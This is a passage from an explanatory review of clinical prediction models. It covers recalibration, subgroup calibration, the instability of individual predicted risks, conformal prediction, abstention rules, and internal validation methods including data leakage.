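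However, the share of malnourished patients the model detected fell from 75% to 35%, while the share of other patients it correctly classified rose from 74% to 93%. Recalibration had lowered the predicted risks, so fewer patients reached the cut-off. A hospital that recalibrates a model has to review its cut-off at the same time, or it will unintentionally change who gets treated.

### What recalibration leaves wrong

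Logistic recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it cannot improve a poor ranking. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (Pall, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) tested a diabetes model on 1.3 million American adults. The model's AUC was 0.742 in people under 40 but 0.607 in those aged 60 or over. Its highest predicted risks were also 10 to 15 percentage points too high. Recalibration could correct these overestimates, but it would leave the older group's AUC at 0.607.

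Recalibration also cannot separate patients to whom the model gave the same risk. In the earlier example, the old and young patients all had a predicted risk of 20%, so any function of that prediction gives both groups the same recalibrated risk. For the same reason, recalibration cannot correct for a missed interaction, such as a blood marker that matters only in patients with diabetes. To fix these errors, the modeller has to change the model itself, which takes more data than adjusting one or two parameters.

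Rebalancing the training data can also do lasting damage. The offset it adds to predicted risks is easy to remove, but Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration could not always correct the resulting miscalibration.

Recalibration also does not make individual risks stable. If two versions of a network give a patient very different logits, recalibrating both with a slope of 0.8 shrinks the difference by a fifth, but the versions still rank that patient's risk differently relative to other patients.

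### Calibration within subgroups

A single correction for all patients depends mostly on the largest group. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a readmission score at a large urban hospital in Tennessee and two smaller hospitals in the same network. When they pooled the patients for recalibration, 88% to 97% came from the urban hospital, so the smaller hospitals got almost the same correction as if they had contributed no data.

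Separate corrections need enough patients in each group. Under the guideline Brown and colleagues used, the two smaller hospitals needed 16,461 and 15,299 patients but had 3,187 and 905. Recalibrating with the available patients brought the predicted risks closer to correct, but the results varied more. Repeating patients to reach the required sample size worked for the hospital with 3,187 patients but not for the one with 905. The guideline is much stricter than Ebrahim's minimum of 500, which was enough to reduce a large error.

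The groups in the New York malnutrition study were large enough. The model overestimated risk more for women than for men, with calibration intercepts of −1.49 and −0.88. Intercept correction shifted the intercepts by 1.89 and 1.27. A single shared constant would have shifted both about equally, so Liou and colleagues seem to have corrected each sex separately. After logistic recalibration, the average gap was 1 percentage point for women and 2 for men. Small differences remained between Black and White patients, whose calibration slopes were 0.91 and 0.82.

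Recalibrating a model separately by sex and then by race does not guarantee correct risks for Black women. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, corrects predictions for many overlapping groups at once. The modeller lists the groups and divides the predicted risks into bands. For each group and band, an algorithm compares the average prediction with the event rate in patients who were not used to train the model. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, the algorithm shifts the predictions for those patients, and it repeats the checks until every difference is within the tolerance. Because the correction depends on group membership as well as predicted risk, it can assign different risks to the old and young patients who both had a predicted risk of 20%.

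There is a strong case for checking calibration within patient groups, since a model can be right on average and consistently wrong for a minority. But these checks take a lot of data. Estimating an event rate of 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 139 patients. Reaching that sample size in each of five risk bands, for a group that makes up a tenth of the population and is spread evenly across the bands, takes about 7,000 patients in all. With ten such groups there are 50 comparisons, and two or three would be expected to look wrong by chance even if the model were perfect.

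In a recalibration sample of 500, the same group would have 50 patients and perhaps five events. The 95% interval for its event rate would be about 3% to 22%, too wide to show whether the model had doubled or halved the group's risk. In small datasets, it is safer to fit one logistic recalibration for everyone and add a ridge-penalized intercept for each of a few groups chosen in advance. A small group's risks then move away from the overall correction only if data from its own patients strongly support the change.

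## How much can one patient's predicted risk be trusted?

A model that is well calibrated on average can still give the same patient a very different risk each time someone retrains it. Some of this prediction instability comes from the chance selection of training patients. Neural networks have further instability because training starts from random weights and processes the patients in a random order. Modellers can measure the instability, reduce part of it, or flag the patients it affects most, but these methods' guarantees apply to averages over many patients.

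### One patient, 100 models

Miller and Blume simulated patients with five predictors, two of them useless, and an outcome that about half of the patients had. They trained each type of model 100 times, each time on a new sample of 500 or 5,000 patients, and applied every version to the same 10,000 test patients. In a second experiment, they reused the same training patients and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

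The study measured instability in two ways. The empirical prediction interval width is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a patient's 100 predicted risks. The empirical decision flip rate is the share of model pairs in which the two models put the patient on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. If 27 of the 100 models put the patient above the threshold and 73 put the patient below it, 27 × 73 = 1,971 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, a flip rate of 0.40. The rate is highest, at about 0.5, when the models split evenly.

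The table gives the interval width, in percentage points, for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

| Model | New sample of 500 | New sample of 5,000 | New seed only, 500 patients | New seed only, 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression with squares and interactions | 41 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 39 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
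| Network with two hidden layers | 49 | 15 | 14 | 9 |

When trained on 500 patients, the two-layer network could plausibly predict a risk anywhere from about 20% to 70% for a patient whose true risk was 45%. The usual performance measures did not reveal this spread, because all the models trained on 500 patients had an average accuracy between 72% and 74% and nearly the same cross-entropy loss.

Regression models can be unstable too. The regression with squares and interactions had only 21 parameters but was about as unstable as the one-layer network with 281. Sensitivity to the seed comes from the training procedure. Standard software finds the single best set of weights for a logistic regression every time. But when Miller and Blume trained the same regression with the step-by-step method that networks use, a new seed changed the predicted risks by 8 to 11 points.

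In Miller and Blume's simulation with 500 patients, changing the seed produced a range of 14 points, and replacing the training data produced a range of 49. With 5,000 patients, the ranges were 9 and 15, so the seed matters relatively more as the data grow. These results only loosely support Miller and Blume's claim that the two effects are comparable.

A wide range of predictions for one patient does not always change the treatment decision. The treatment threshold in the simulation was about 53%. For the two-layer network trained on 500 patients, the flip rate was 0.40 at true risks of 40% to 50% but only 0.02 at 20% to 30%, where the predictions still spanned 41 points. Miller and Blume found the same in real data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The network's predictions varied most for high-risk patients, but the treatment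 threshold was only about 7%, so predictions of 25% and 60% from two versions of a model would both lead to treatment. The difference still matters to a doctor who has to tell the family how likely the patient is to die.

### Instability in very large datasets

In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) had already shown the effect of the random seed in the records of 1.6 million people at Stanford. For each of four outcomes, they trained ten networks on the same data to predict emergency admissions in the next 30 days. A care manager can phone only a limited number of patients, so the researchers compared how the networks ranked people, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. If there are no ties, two models put a fraction (1 − τ)/2 of patient pairs in opposite orders.

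For all emergency admissions, τ was 0.93 for the networks and 0.96 for logistic regression. For diabetes admissions, it was 0.91 for logistic regression but 0.59 for the networks, so two networks disagreed about the order of roughly one pair in five. The diabetes data contained only 701 admissions across 5 million monthly predictions, which probably explains much of the difference. For chronic lung disease, however, the networks had a slightly higher τ than logistic regression.

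A patient's predicted risk can still vary between models chosen for good performance. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, built 1,000 regression models of ten-year cardiovascular risk at each of several sample sizes. Among women with a risk of 9% to 10%, close to the British threshold for offering statins, the middle 90% of predictions typically spanned 14 percentage points when each model used 1,434 women, the minimum given by a sample-size formula. With 10,000 women the span was 5.2 points, and keeping only the third of those models with the best discrimination reduced it to 4.3.

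### Five methods, one patient

A patient's predicted risk can also differ between modelling methods, and retraining the chosen model cannot reveal this. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five kinds of model to data from 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, 1,146 of whom had one. All five used the same six predictors and had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84. The table shows the risks they predicted for two of the patients.

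| Model | Patient 195 | Patient 1142 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.1% | 36% |
| Neural network | 1.2% | 37% |
| Random forest | 0% | 3% |

Doctors commonly order further tests for this diagnosis when the predicted risk is above 2%. Patient 195 was above this threshold with ridge regression (2.8%) and a support vector machine (10%), but not with the other three models, so the decision to test would have depended on which model the doctor used. Patient 1142 was above the threshold with all five models.

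Some of the disagreement is ordinary miscalibration, which was clear in the random forest and the support vector machine. The network's results at the 2% threshold also don't fit the researchers' description of it as well calibrated. About 5% of the patients it classified as low-risk had a clot, but with a calibrated model, fewer than 2% of the patients below that threshold would have one. Yusufujiang and colleagues also assessed all five models on the same patients they had used to build them, so the models probably look better than they would in new patients.

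### How many similar patients stand behind a prediction?

Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, turn instability into a number of patients. If a doctor could observe N people with exactly the same predictor values and a risk of p, the event rate among them would have a variance of p(1 − p)/N. The effective sample size is the N at which this equals the variance of the model's prediction:

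N = p(1 − p) / V(predicted risk)

If a patient's predicted risk is 20%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across retrained models, then N = (0.2 × 0.8)/0.04² = 100. The prediction is therefore as precise as an event rate estimated from 100 similar patients.

Thomassen and colleagues calculated this for five models that predict death after a heart attack, each trained on the same 23,034 American patients from GUSTO-I. The last column below gives the standard deviation that the median implies for a patient with a 7% risk.

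| Model | Median effective sample size | Range | Standard deviation at a 7% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 to 63,125 | 0.5 points |
| Elastic net (ridge and lasso combined) | 1,930 | 59 to 6,299 | 0.6 points |
| XGBoost | 353 | 3 to 2,595 | 1.4 points |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 to 942 | 1.8 points |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 to 1,643 | 13 points |

In 17,796 patients from other countries, all five models had AUCs of 0.82 or 0.83 and calibration slopes between 0.96 and 1.04. A hospital could not tell from these figures that the typical random forest prediction was only about as precise as an estimate from four patients. The researchers used the forest's default settings, which usually grow deep trees, so each prediction may depend on very few training patients.

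Effective sample size measures only how much a prediction varies, and a stable prediction can still be wrong. A model that gave everyone the event rate would have an effective sample size of 23,034 for every patient. With logistic regression, the effective sample size for some people at very low risk even exceeded the number of patients in the study, because the model assumes a particular shape for each effect and so uses data from all kinds of patients to estimate each person's risk. If the assumed shape is wrong, these large effective sample sizes are misleading.

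### Checking a finished model with the bootstrap

A hospital has one dataset, so it cannot draw 100 new samples as Miller and Blume did. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend imitating new samples by resampling the patients:

1. Build the model and record its predicted risk for every patient.
2. Draw a sample of the same size with replacement, so some patients appear several times and others not at all.
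3. Repeat the whole model-building process on this sample, including any tuning and selection of predictors. For a network, this should include a new seed.
4. Use the new model to predict the risks of the original patients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.

A prediction instability plot shows each patient's original predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the risks predicted by the new models on the vertical axis. If the model is stable, the points lie close to the diagonal. Riley and Collins also average the absolute difference between the original and new predictions, and plot the calibration curves of all the new models together.

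They tried this on random subsets of the GUSTO-I data. In the table, the models with 27 predictors include 20 that are pure noise.

| Model | Patients (deaths) | Average gap | Example of one original risk and its 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 7 predictors | 300 (21) | 3.0 points | 50%: 10% to 80% |
| Logistic regression, 27 predictors | 752 (53) | 3.8 points | 30%: 5% to 70% |
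| Lasso, 27 predictors | 752 (53) | 2.9 points | 30%: 10% to 60% |
| Lasso, 7 predictors | 752 (53) | 1.9 points | 40%: 20% to 60% |

Riley and Collins trained a random forest on 752 patients with seven predictors. The average gap was 4.7 points with default settings and 1.9 points when they limited the trees to three levels. When they held back 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate the smaller trees, the gap rose to 4.5 points. Recalibration can therefore make individual risks less stable when it leaves fewer patients for training.

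The bootstrap measures how much a patient's predicted risk varies across resamples, and a prediction that varies little can still be wrong. It is also slow, because 200 repetitions of a process that tries 50 settings for a network require training at least 10,000 networks.

### Averaging several networks

An ensemble trains several networks with different seeds and averages their predicted risks. The networks' errors partly cancel, and the Brier score of the averaged prediction is mathematically guaranteed to be no worse than the networks' average Brier score. The ensemble can still be worse than its best member, and it is not guaranteed to be well calibrated. Averaging makes extreme predictions more moderate, which helps when the networks are overconfident but makes the ensemble underconfident if they were already well calibrated.

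In the Stanford data, Lopez-Martinez and colleagues found that averaging raised τ for emergency admissions from 0.93 to 0.98, slightly above the value for logistic regression. The share of patient pairs ranked in opposite orders fell from about 3.4% to 1%. But that dataset was so large that the random seed was probably the main source of instability.

With few patients, averaging networks trained from different seeds helps much less, because every network learns from the same chance sample. If the effects of the seed and the sample are independent, averaging ten two-layer networks divides the variance due to the seed by ten and leaves the rest unchanged. A rough calculation from Miller and Blume's figures for 500 patients, where the seed alone produces a 95% range of 14 points, suggests that the total range would shrink only from 49 points to √(49² − 14² + 14²/10), or about 47.

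Disagreement between the ensemble's members, which modellers often use to measure uncertainty, would understate it here. For a patient near 45% risk, the members' predictions would span about 14 points, but training on a different 500 patients could have moved the prediction across a 49-point range. Training each member on a separate bootstrap sample would give a more realistic spread.

### Dropout and Bayesian networks

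Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Ordinary dropout switches off hidden units at random during training, and the Monte Carlo version, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, also does this during prediction. The modeller runs the same patient's data through the network, say, 100 times, and takes the average as the predicted risk and the spread as its uncertainty.

The spread depends heavily on a setting that the modeller chooses. Suppose 40 hidden units each add 0.05 to a patient's logit, for a total of 2, or a risk of 88%. If each unit has a probability d of switching off, and the remaining units are scaled up to compensate, the variance of the logit is

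40 × 0.05² × d/(1 − d)

The 95% range for the risk is about 86% to 90% at a dropout rate of 10%, and 80% to 93% at a rate of 50%. The formula does not include the number of training patients, so two networks with the same weights would have the same range even if one was trained on 500 patients and the other on 500,000. Gal and Ghahramani justified the method as an approximation to a Bayesian network, but this does not guarantee that the range contains the true risk. Miller and Blume's simulation suggests a useful test, which they did not run. With 500 training patients, the method should give a range about 49 percentage points wide for a patient whose risk is near 45%.

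A Bayesian network replaces each weight with a probability distribution. The modeller first states how plausible different weights are before seeing the data (the prior), and the training patients then narrow this down. The predicted risk is an average over all the weights that remain plausible:

risk = average of p(x, w) over w, weighted by how plausible w is given the data

Here p(x, w) is the risk that a network with weights w predicts for a patient with predictor values x. Averaging over w makes uncertain predictions less extreme. For example, if a patient's logit has a mean of 2.2 (a risk of 90%) and a standard deviation of 1.5, the average risk is 83%.

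If the prior and the form of the model are right, the risks and their intervals are correct on average over the situations that the prior describes. But nobody knows the right prior for a network's weights, and the exact calculation is not feasible for most networks, so software approximates it. Much of the practical experience comes from simpler models. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Fanconi and colleagues used Bayesian logistic regression to predict which cancer patients would need acute care after starting chemotherapy. They flagged patients whose interval included the 20% threshold, and found wider intervals for Black patients than for other groups.

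TabPFN-type networks also average over many possible explanations of the data, but they return a single risk for each patient. The output is the same 20% risk of death whether it is based on three earlier patients who all survived or on 100 similar patients, 20 of whom died.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible outcomes instead of a risk. For a yes-or-no outcome, the set can contain "yes", "no", both or neither. The modeller trains any model on some of the patients and uses m others for calibration:

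1. For each calibration patient, calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For 90% coverage, take the score in position 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
3. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 calibration patients, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 30%. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% gets only "no", and one with a predicted risk of 40% gets both "yes" and "no".

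The method guarantees that the set will contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time if the new patient comes from the same source as the calibration patients. In that case, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any position among all m + 1 scores, so the chance that it is no higher than the cut-off is at least 90%. The guarantee holds for any model, even a very bad one. But the 90% is an average over all patients and all the calibration samples that the modeller might have drawn.

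The pneumonia model from the first section shows how an average can hide differences between groups. Its four equal groups had actual rates of 25%, 33%, 67% and 75%. If its 480 patients are the calibration sample and the target is 80% coverage, the cut-off is 0.8.

| Predicted risk | Conformal set | Share whose outcome is in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No pneumonia | 75% |
| 20% | Both | 100% |
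| 80% | Both | 100% |
| 90% | Pneumonia | 75% |

Overall coverage is 87.5%, which is above the target, but each definite answer has only a 75% chance of being right. Patients whose prediction set contains both outcomes raise the average, because such a set can't be wrong.

A conformal set also does not correct overconfidence. If the modeller replaced the four predicted risks with the correct ones, the scores would stay in the same order and every patient would get the same set. In general, dividing all the logits by a constant leaves the sets unchanged, so they are the same whether the model predicts 99% or 91%. A doctor with a treatment threshold of 20% needs to know the probability, which a 90% set does not provide.

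The gap is wider when the outcome is rare. If 5% of patients die, predicting "survives" for every patient achieves 95% coverage. Modellers can require 90% coverage separately among patients who die and patients who survive, but this takes at least nine deaths in the calibration sample. If that sample is a fifth of a dataset with 30 deaths, it contains only about six. With so few deaths, the guarantee holds only if every patient's prediction set includes death.

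### The 2026 fatty-liver study

*Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (Zhang, 2026) applied the method to data from health examinations in Guangzhou, China, using 1,312 people to train boosted trees and 437 for calibration. The prediction sets contained the true diagnosis for 91.3% of 850 test patients from three centres, against a target of 90%, and had 1.12 diagnoses on average.

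An average set size of 1.12 means that 12% of people got both outcomes. No set was empty, because a cut-off high enough to allow both outcomes for some people allows at least the likelier outcome for everyone. A set containing both outcomes can't be wrong, so all the errors fell on the 88% who got one outcome, and about 10% of those predictions were wrong.

Zhang reports coverage of 90% to 92% in every subgroup by age, sex, body mass index and diabetes. These figures are averages within large groups, and Zhang does not report coverage by diagnosis. About 318 of the 850 people had fatty liver, and about 74 sets were wrong. If all of those errors were in people with fatty liver, coverage among them would be 77%.

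The study also redrew the calibration sample 1,000 times and found that coverage never fell below 90%. Zhang presents this as consistent with the theorem, but the theorem does not guarantee it. With 437 calibration patients and no tied scores, true coverage varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so over 40% of samples should fall below 90%. Zhang suggests that ties raised the coverage. The new calibration samples also came from the pooled training data, and the guarantee would not apply if they included people whose outcomes had been used to train the model.

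Zhang turns the sets into a "conformalized risk score" by adding 0.05 to the predicted risk of everyone whose set contains both outcomes. This may be a reasonable way to send doubtful cases for more tests, but the score is no longer a probability. If the original risks were correct, these people's scores are 5 percentage points too high.

### Letting the model abstain

A model can also abstain, leaving some patients to a doctor's judgement or to further tests. It might do so when the predicted risk is close to the threshold, when an uncertainty interval includes the threshold (as in the chemotherapy study), or when a conformal set contains both outcomes. Abstaining doesn't by itself guarantee that the remaining predictions are reliable, so the modeller has to report how many patients the model leaves out and how often it is right about the others.

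The gain in accuracy from abstaining can be small. If the pneumonia model classifies every patient using a 50% risk cutoff, it is right for 71% of them. If it abstains on the middle two risk groups, which contain half of all patients, it is right for 75% of the rest. In the fatty-liver study, abstaining on the 12% of people assigned both outcomes still leaves an error rate of about 10%.

Overconfidence also undermines abstention rules that use the predicted risk. Suppose the pneumonia model reports a prediction only when it gives one outcome a probability of at least 80%. It will report one for all 480 patients, although it would abstain for every one of them if it used the correct risks.

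It makes sense to withhold a patient's prediction only if retraining the model would change the predicted risk a lot and move it across a treatment threshold. A risk close to 50% is not necessarily a reason to abstain, because half of a well-studied group of patients may really have the outcome, and more training data would not change that. Patients whose risk would change a lot on retraining often belong to groups with little training data, so a hospital should check who ends up without a prediction.

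### Should doctors and patients see the uncertainty?

Riley and colleagues argue that developers should report the uncertainty of individual risks. Their main example is a lasso model of death after a heart attack, built on data from 500 patients, 35 of whom died. It gave one patient a risk of 24%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 58%. A reviewer or hospital that sees only the 24% cannot tell how weak the evidence behind it is. Intervals also show whether predictions are much less certain for some groups of patients, and doctors need them to answer patients who ask how uncertain their predicted risk is.

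Opponents, such as Kattan and Gerds (cited by Riley and colleagues), say that a probability already expresses uncertainty. A patient who hears that 30 in 100 similar people die within five years does not know whether they will be one of the 30, and adding uncertainty about the probability itself may only confuse them. Some also worry that it makes patients anxious and less trusting. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution for similar reasons.

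Decision theory supports part of the opponents' case. The net benefit of treating a patient rises in a straight line with the patient's risk, so if the risk is uncertain, the expected benefit depends only on the average risk. A patient whose risk averages 10% should make the same choice today whether the interval is 9% to 11% or 2% to 30%.

But the average has to account for the uncertainty. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 5% or more. The fitted regression gave him a risk of 5.1%, while the average over bootstrap models was 4.7%, which reverses the recommendation. The width of the interval also matters if there is a third option, such as another test. Given a predicted risk of 0.5% with an interval of 0.1% to 10%, an 85-year-old with several illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might want more information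 before deciding.

Patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to hear about the uncertainty of their own predictions. One member of a bone cancer group called telling patients "ethically mandatory", but accepted that some would rather not know. Riley and colleagues do not recommend showing uncertainty intervals to every patient by default, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. For a model built on a few hundred patients, the case for showing intervals to the people who decide whether to use it is much stronger than the case for giving them to patients in every consultation.

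There is less agreement on how to present the uncertainty. CRASH, an online calculator for head injuries, shows an interval next to the risk, such as 59% (48% to 69%). Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients how many similar people the prediction is effectively based on, which may prompt useful questions, such as whether any of them were women. For either format, developers must supply more than the final model, for example all 200 bootstrap versions. Both formats can also reassure people too much. A narrow interval accounts only for chance in the selection of training patients, so the model may still be badly calibrated for the doctor's own patients.

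## How should a model built on few patients be tested on its own data?

Internal validation uses the development dataset to estimate how well a model will predict in new patients from the same source. Developers usually have no other data. With few patients, it is generally best to train the final model on all of them and estimate its performance by repeating the whole modelling process on resampled data. Holding out a single random test set leaves fewer events for training and still gives an imprecise estimate. No method gives a reliable estimate if information about the test patients reaches the model during training, as happens in many published studies.

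### Why training performance misleads

In *A deep-learning approach to predict mortality in very-low-birth-weight infants*, Bozhbanbayeva, Abilbayeva and colleagues (2026) compared three models on 958 infants in intensive care in Kazakhstan, 244 of whom died. They trained the models on 672 infants and tested them on the other 286. The C-index is a version of the AUC for survival data.

| Model | C-index in training infants | C-index in test infants |
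|---|---|---|
| DeepSurv, a neural network | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Random survival forest | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cox regression | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The forest performed best on the training infants, far ahead of Cox regression, but on the test infants it was only slightly better than Cox regression and clearly worse than the network. Training performance therefore exaggerates how good a model is and can favour the wrong model, because the most flexible methods gain most from fitting chance patterns.

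The exaggeration also varies widely between samples. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) repeatedly drew samples of patients from a trauma trial and fitted a logistic regression with four real predictors and ten useless ones. A model built on all 20,207 patients had an AUC of 0.815. Sample sizes started at 200 patients, and in the smallest samples the AUC in the training patients ranged from 0.7 to almost 1.

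### What a single split costs

The simplest remedy is to set aside a random 20% or 30% of patients for testing. Suppose a test set has 200 patients, 20 of whom have the outcome, and the model's AUC is 0.80. For an AUC of 0.80 and a fairly rare outcome, the standard error is roughly

0.27 / √(number of events)

With 20 events, the standard error is 0.06, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.92, and the model could be mediocre or excellent. Adding another 1,800 patients without the outcome would hardly narrow the interval, because the formula depends on the number of events.

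Calibration is even harder to measure. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for a perfectly calibrated model with an AUC of 0.80 and an event rate of 10%.

| Test set | AUC | Observed-to-expected ratio | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 patients, 20 events | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.66 to 1.52 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1,000 patients, 100 events | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.83 to 1.20 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 2,000 patients, 200 events | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.88 to 1.14 | 0.85 to 1.15 |

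With 20 events, a slope of 0.6 is compatible with perfect calibration, and a slope of 1 is compatible with severe overconfidence.

A split also weakens the model. When Collins and colleagues trained on 70% of each sample and tested on 30%, the test AUC in small samples was highly variable and on average well below the AUC of the model built on all patients. In large samples the split did no harm, but the test results added little information beyond the training performance. They object to calling the two parts independent, since both come from the same source, and warn that researchers may repeat the split until they get a result they like.

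Chance can also make the training and test sets differ. In the study of very-low-birth-weight infants, 24% of the training infants died, compared with 29% of the test infants, so a model whose average predicted risk exactly matched the death rate in one group would be off in the other.

The usual confidence interval for a performance estimate treats the model as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty due to the development sample. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, split the variance of each estimate into a part due to the test sample and a part due to the development sample. In their case study, the development sample accounted for 12% of the variance of the Brier score but 78% for the calibration slope. An interval for the slope that included both parts would be about twice as wide as the usual one. A team deciding whether to release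 a particular model can reasonably use the narrower interval, while the wider one is more relevant to whether the same method would work with another sample.

### Repeated and nested cross-validation

Cross-validation can both choose a model's penalty and test the model, because it predicts each patient's outcome with a temporary model trained without that patient's fold, or part of the data. The modeller then trains the final model on all the patients. The performance estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic because the temporary models learn from less data than the final model.

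Repeated cross-validation runs the procedure several times with different random folds and averages the results. This makes them depend less on any one division of the data, but it does not add patients. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that the folds share most of their training data, so the spread of the scores across folds is not a confidence interval.

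Nested cross-validation is for models with settings to tune, such as the strength of weight decay. If the modeller tries 50 settings and reports the best cross-validated score, that score is partly due to luck. Nested cross-validation runs a second cross-validation inside each training set to choose the setting, then tests the chosen model on the outer fold, which had no influence on the choice. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 50 settings, the model is trained 5 × (5 × 50 + 1) = 1,255 times. Baygin and colleagues note that nested cross-validation adds little if the developers fixed the whole model in advance.

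When the outcome is rare, each fold may have too few events to estimate a calibration slope. With 30 deaths and ten folds, for example, each fold has only about three deaths. The modeller can pool the predictions from all the folds and calculate one slope, but pooling can distort the AUC. A model that always predicts the death rate of its training patients should have an AUC of 0.5. In leave-one-out cross-validation on 100 patients with 10 deaths, this model predicts a risk of 9/99 (9.1%) when the left-out patient died and 10/99 (10.1%) when the patient survived. Every patient who died therefore gets a lower risk than every survivor, and the pooled AUC is 0.

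Cross-validation also remains imprecise when events are few. In simulations of suicide prediction, Minus and colleagues found that the bias of the cross-validated AUC depended on the number of events, not the event rate. Once there were about 1,000 events, the bias was close to zero and standard 95% confidence intervals became reliable.

### Bootstrap optimism correction

The bootstrap estimates how much the training performance exaggerates, and subtracts that amount. Collins and colleagues give these steps:

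1. Build the model on all the patients and measure its performance on them.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample and repeat the whole modelling process on it, as in the stability check described earlier.
3. Measure the new model's performance in the bootstrap sample and in the original patients. The difference is the optimism.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times and average the optimism.
5. Subtract the average from the performance in step 1.

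Suppose an unpenalized logistic regression has an AUC of 0.85 and a calibration slope of 1 in its training patients. Three bootstrap samples are enough to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Bootstrap sample | AUC in the sample | AUC in original patients | Optimism | Slope in original patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

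The average optimism is 0.06, so the corrected AUC is 0.79. Each bootstrap model has a slope of exactly 1 in its own sample, so the average optimism of the slope is 0.20 and the corrected slope is 0.80.

In the trauma data, this method came closer to the large-sample AUC than a split did. It works less well for models that can memorise patients. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original patients, so step 3 tests the new model largely on patients it was trained on. If the outcome is a coin flip, a model that memorises its training patients and predicts at random for everyone else is 100% accurate in the bootstrap sample. It is about 82% accurate in the original patients, because it is right for the 63% it was trained on and for half of the rest. The estimated optimism is therefore 18 percentage points. Subtracting this from the original model's 100% apparent accuracy gives a corrected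 accuracy of 82%, although the model is right only half the time in new patients.

Two variants use the patients left out of each bootstrap sample. The .632 estimator gives their results a weight of 0.632 and the training performance a weight of 0.368, which yields 68% in this example. The .632+ estimator gives the left-out patients more weight when overfitting is severe, and here it yields the correct 50%. *Beyond AUC*, a review for cancer doctors, suggests .632+ for small samples because the standard correction can still be too optimistic.

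*Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* found that the bootstrap correction was also inaccurate in practice, for a suicide risk model, and recommends checking such corrections against cross-validation.

The table compares the cost of each method for a network with 50 candidate settings, tuned by five-fold cross-validation unless stated otherwise.

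| Method | Trainings, including the final model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single split | About 250 | Loses events for training and tests on few |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times, settings fixed in advance | About 50 | Too optimistic if the same folds chose the settings |
| Nested cross-validation | About 1,500 | Slow, and imprecise when events are few |
| Bootstrap with 500 samples | About 125,000 | Too optimistic for models that memorise |

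The bootstrap is a good default for a small regression model, but for a neural network, repeated cross-validation with all tuning inside the training folds is safer and takes much less computation. Collins and colleagues accept a single split when a model is too slow to retrain, but only if the training and test sets are both very large.

### How test information leaks into training

Data leakage means that a model benefits in testing from information it would not have about a new patient.

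| Leak | Why it inflates the results | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing values before splitting | The test patients' values influence the ones filled in | Fit the imputation on the training patients of each fold |
| Selecting predictors before splitting | The selection uses the test patients' outcomes | Repeat the selection inside each fold |
| Oversampling before splitting | Copies or blends of test patients enter the training set | Oversample only training patients, if at all |
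| Several stays of one patient on both sides | The model can identify the patient | Assign whole patients to folds |
| Variables recorded after the outcome | The predictor gives the outcome away | Fix the time of prediction and use only what was on record by then |
| Tuning on the test set | The best score is partly luck | Use nested cross-validation, or open the test set once |

Some of these leaks matter more than others. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared a correct and a leaky analysis of the same split 600 times, using eight datasets and no neural networks. Selecting predictors before splitting raised the AUC by 1.9 percentage points on average, and by about 5 points on two of the smallest datasets. Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training set added 1.5 points, or 2.6 for random forests. Filling in missing values with medians from the whole dataset had almost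 no effect. However, Sharma deleted those values at random, so the result may not hold when missingness is informative. It also may not hold for more elaborate imputation.

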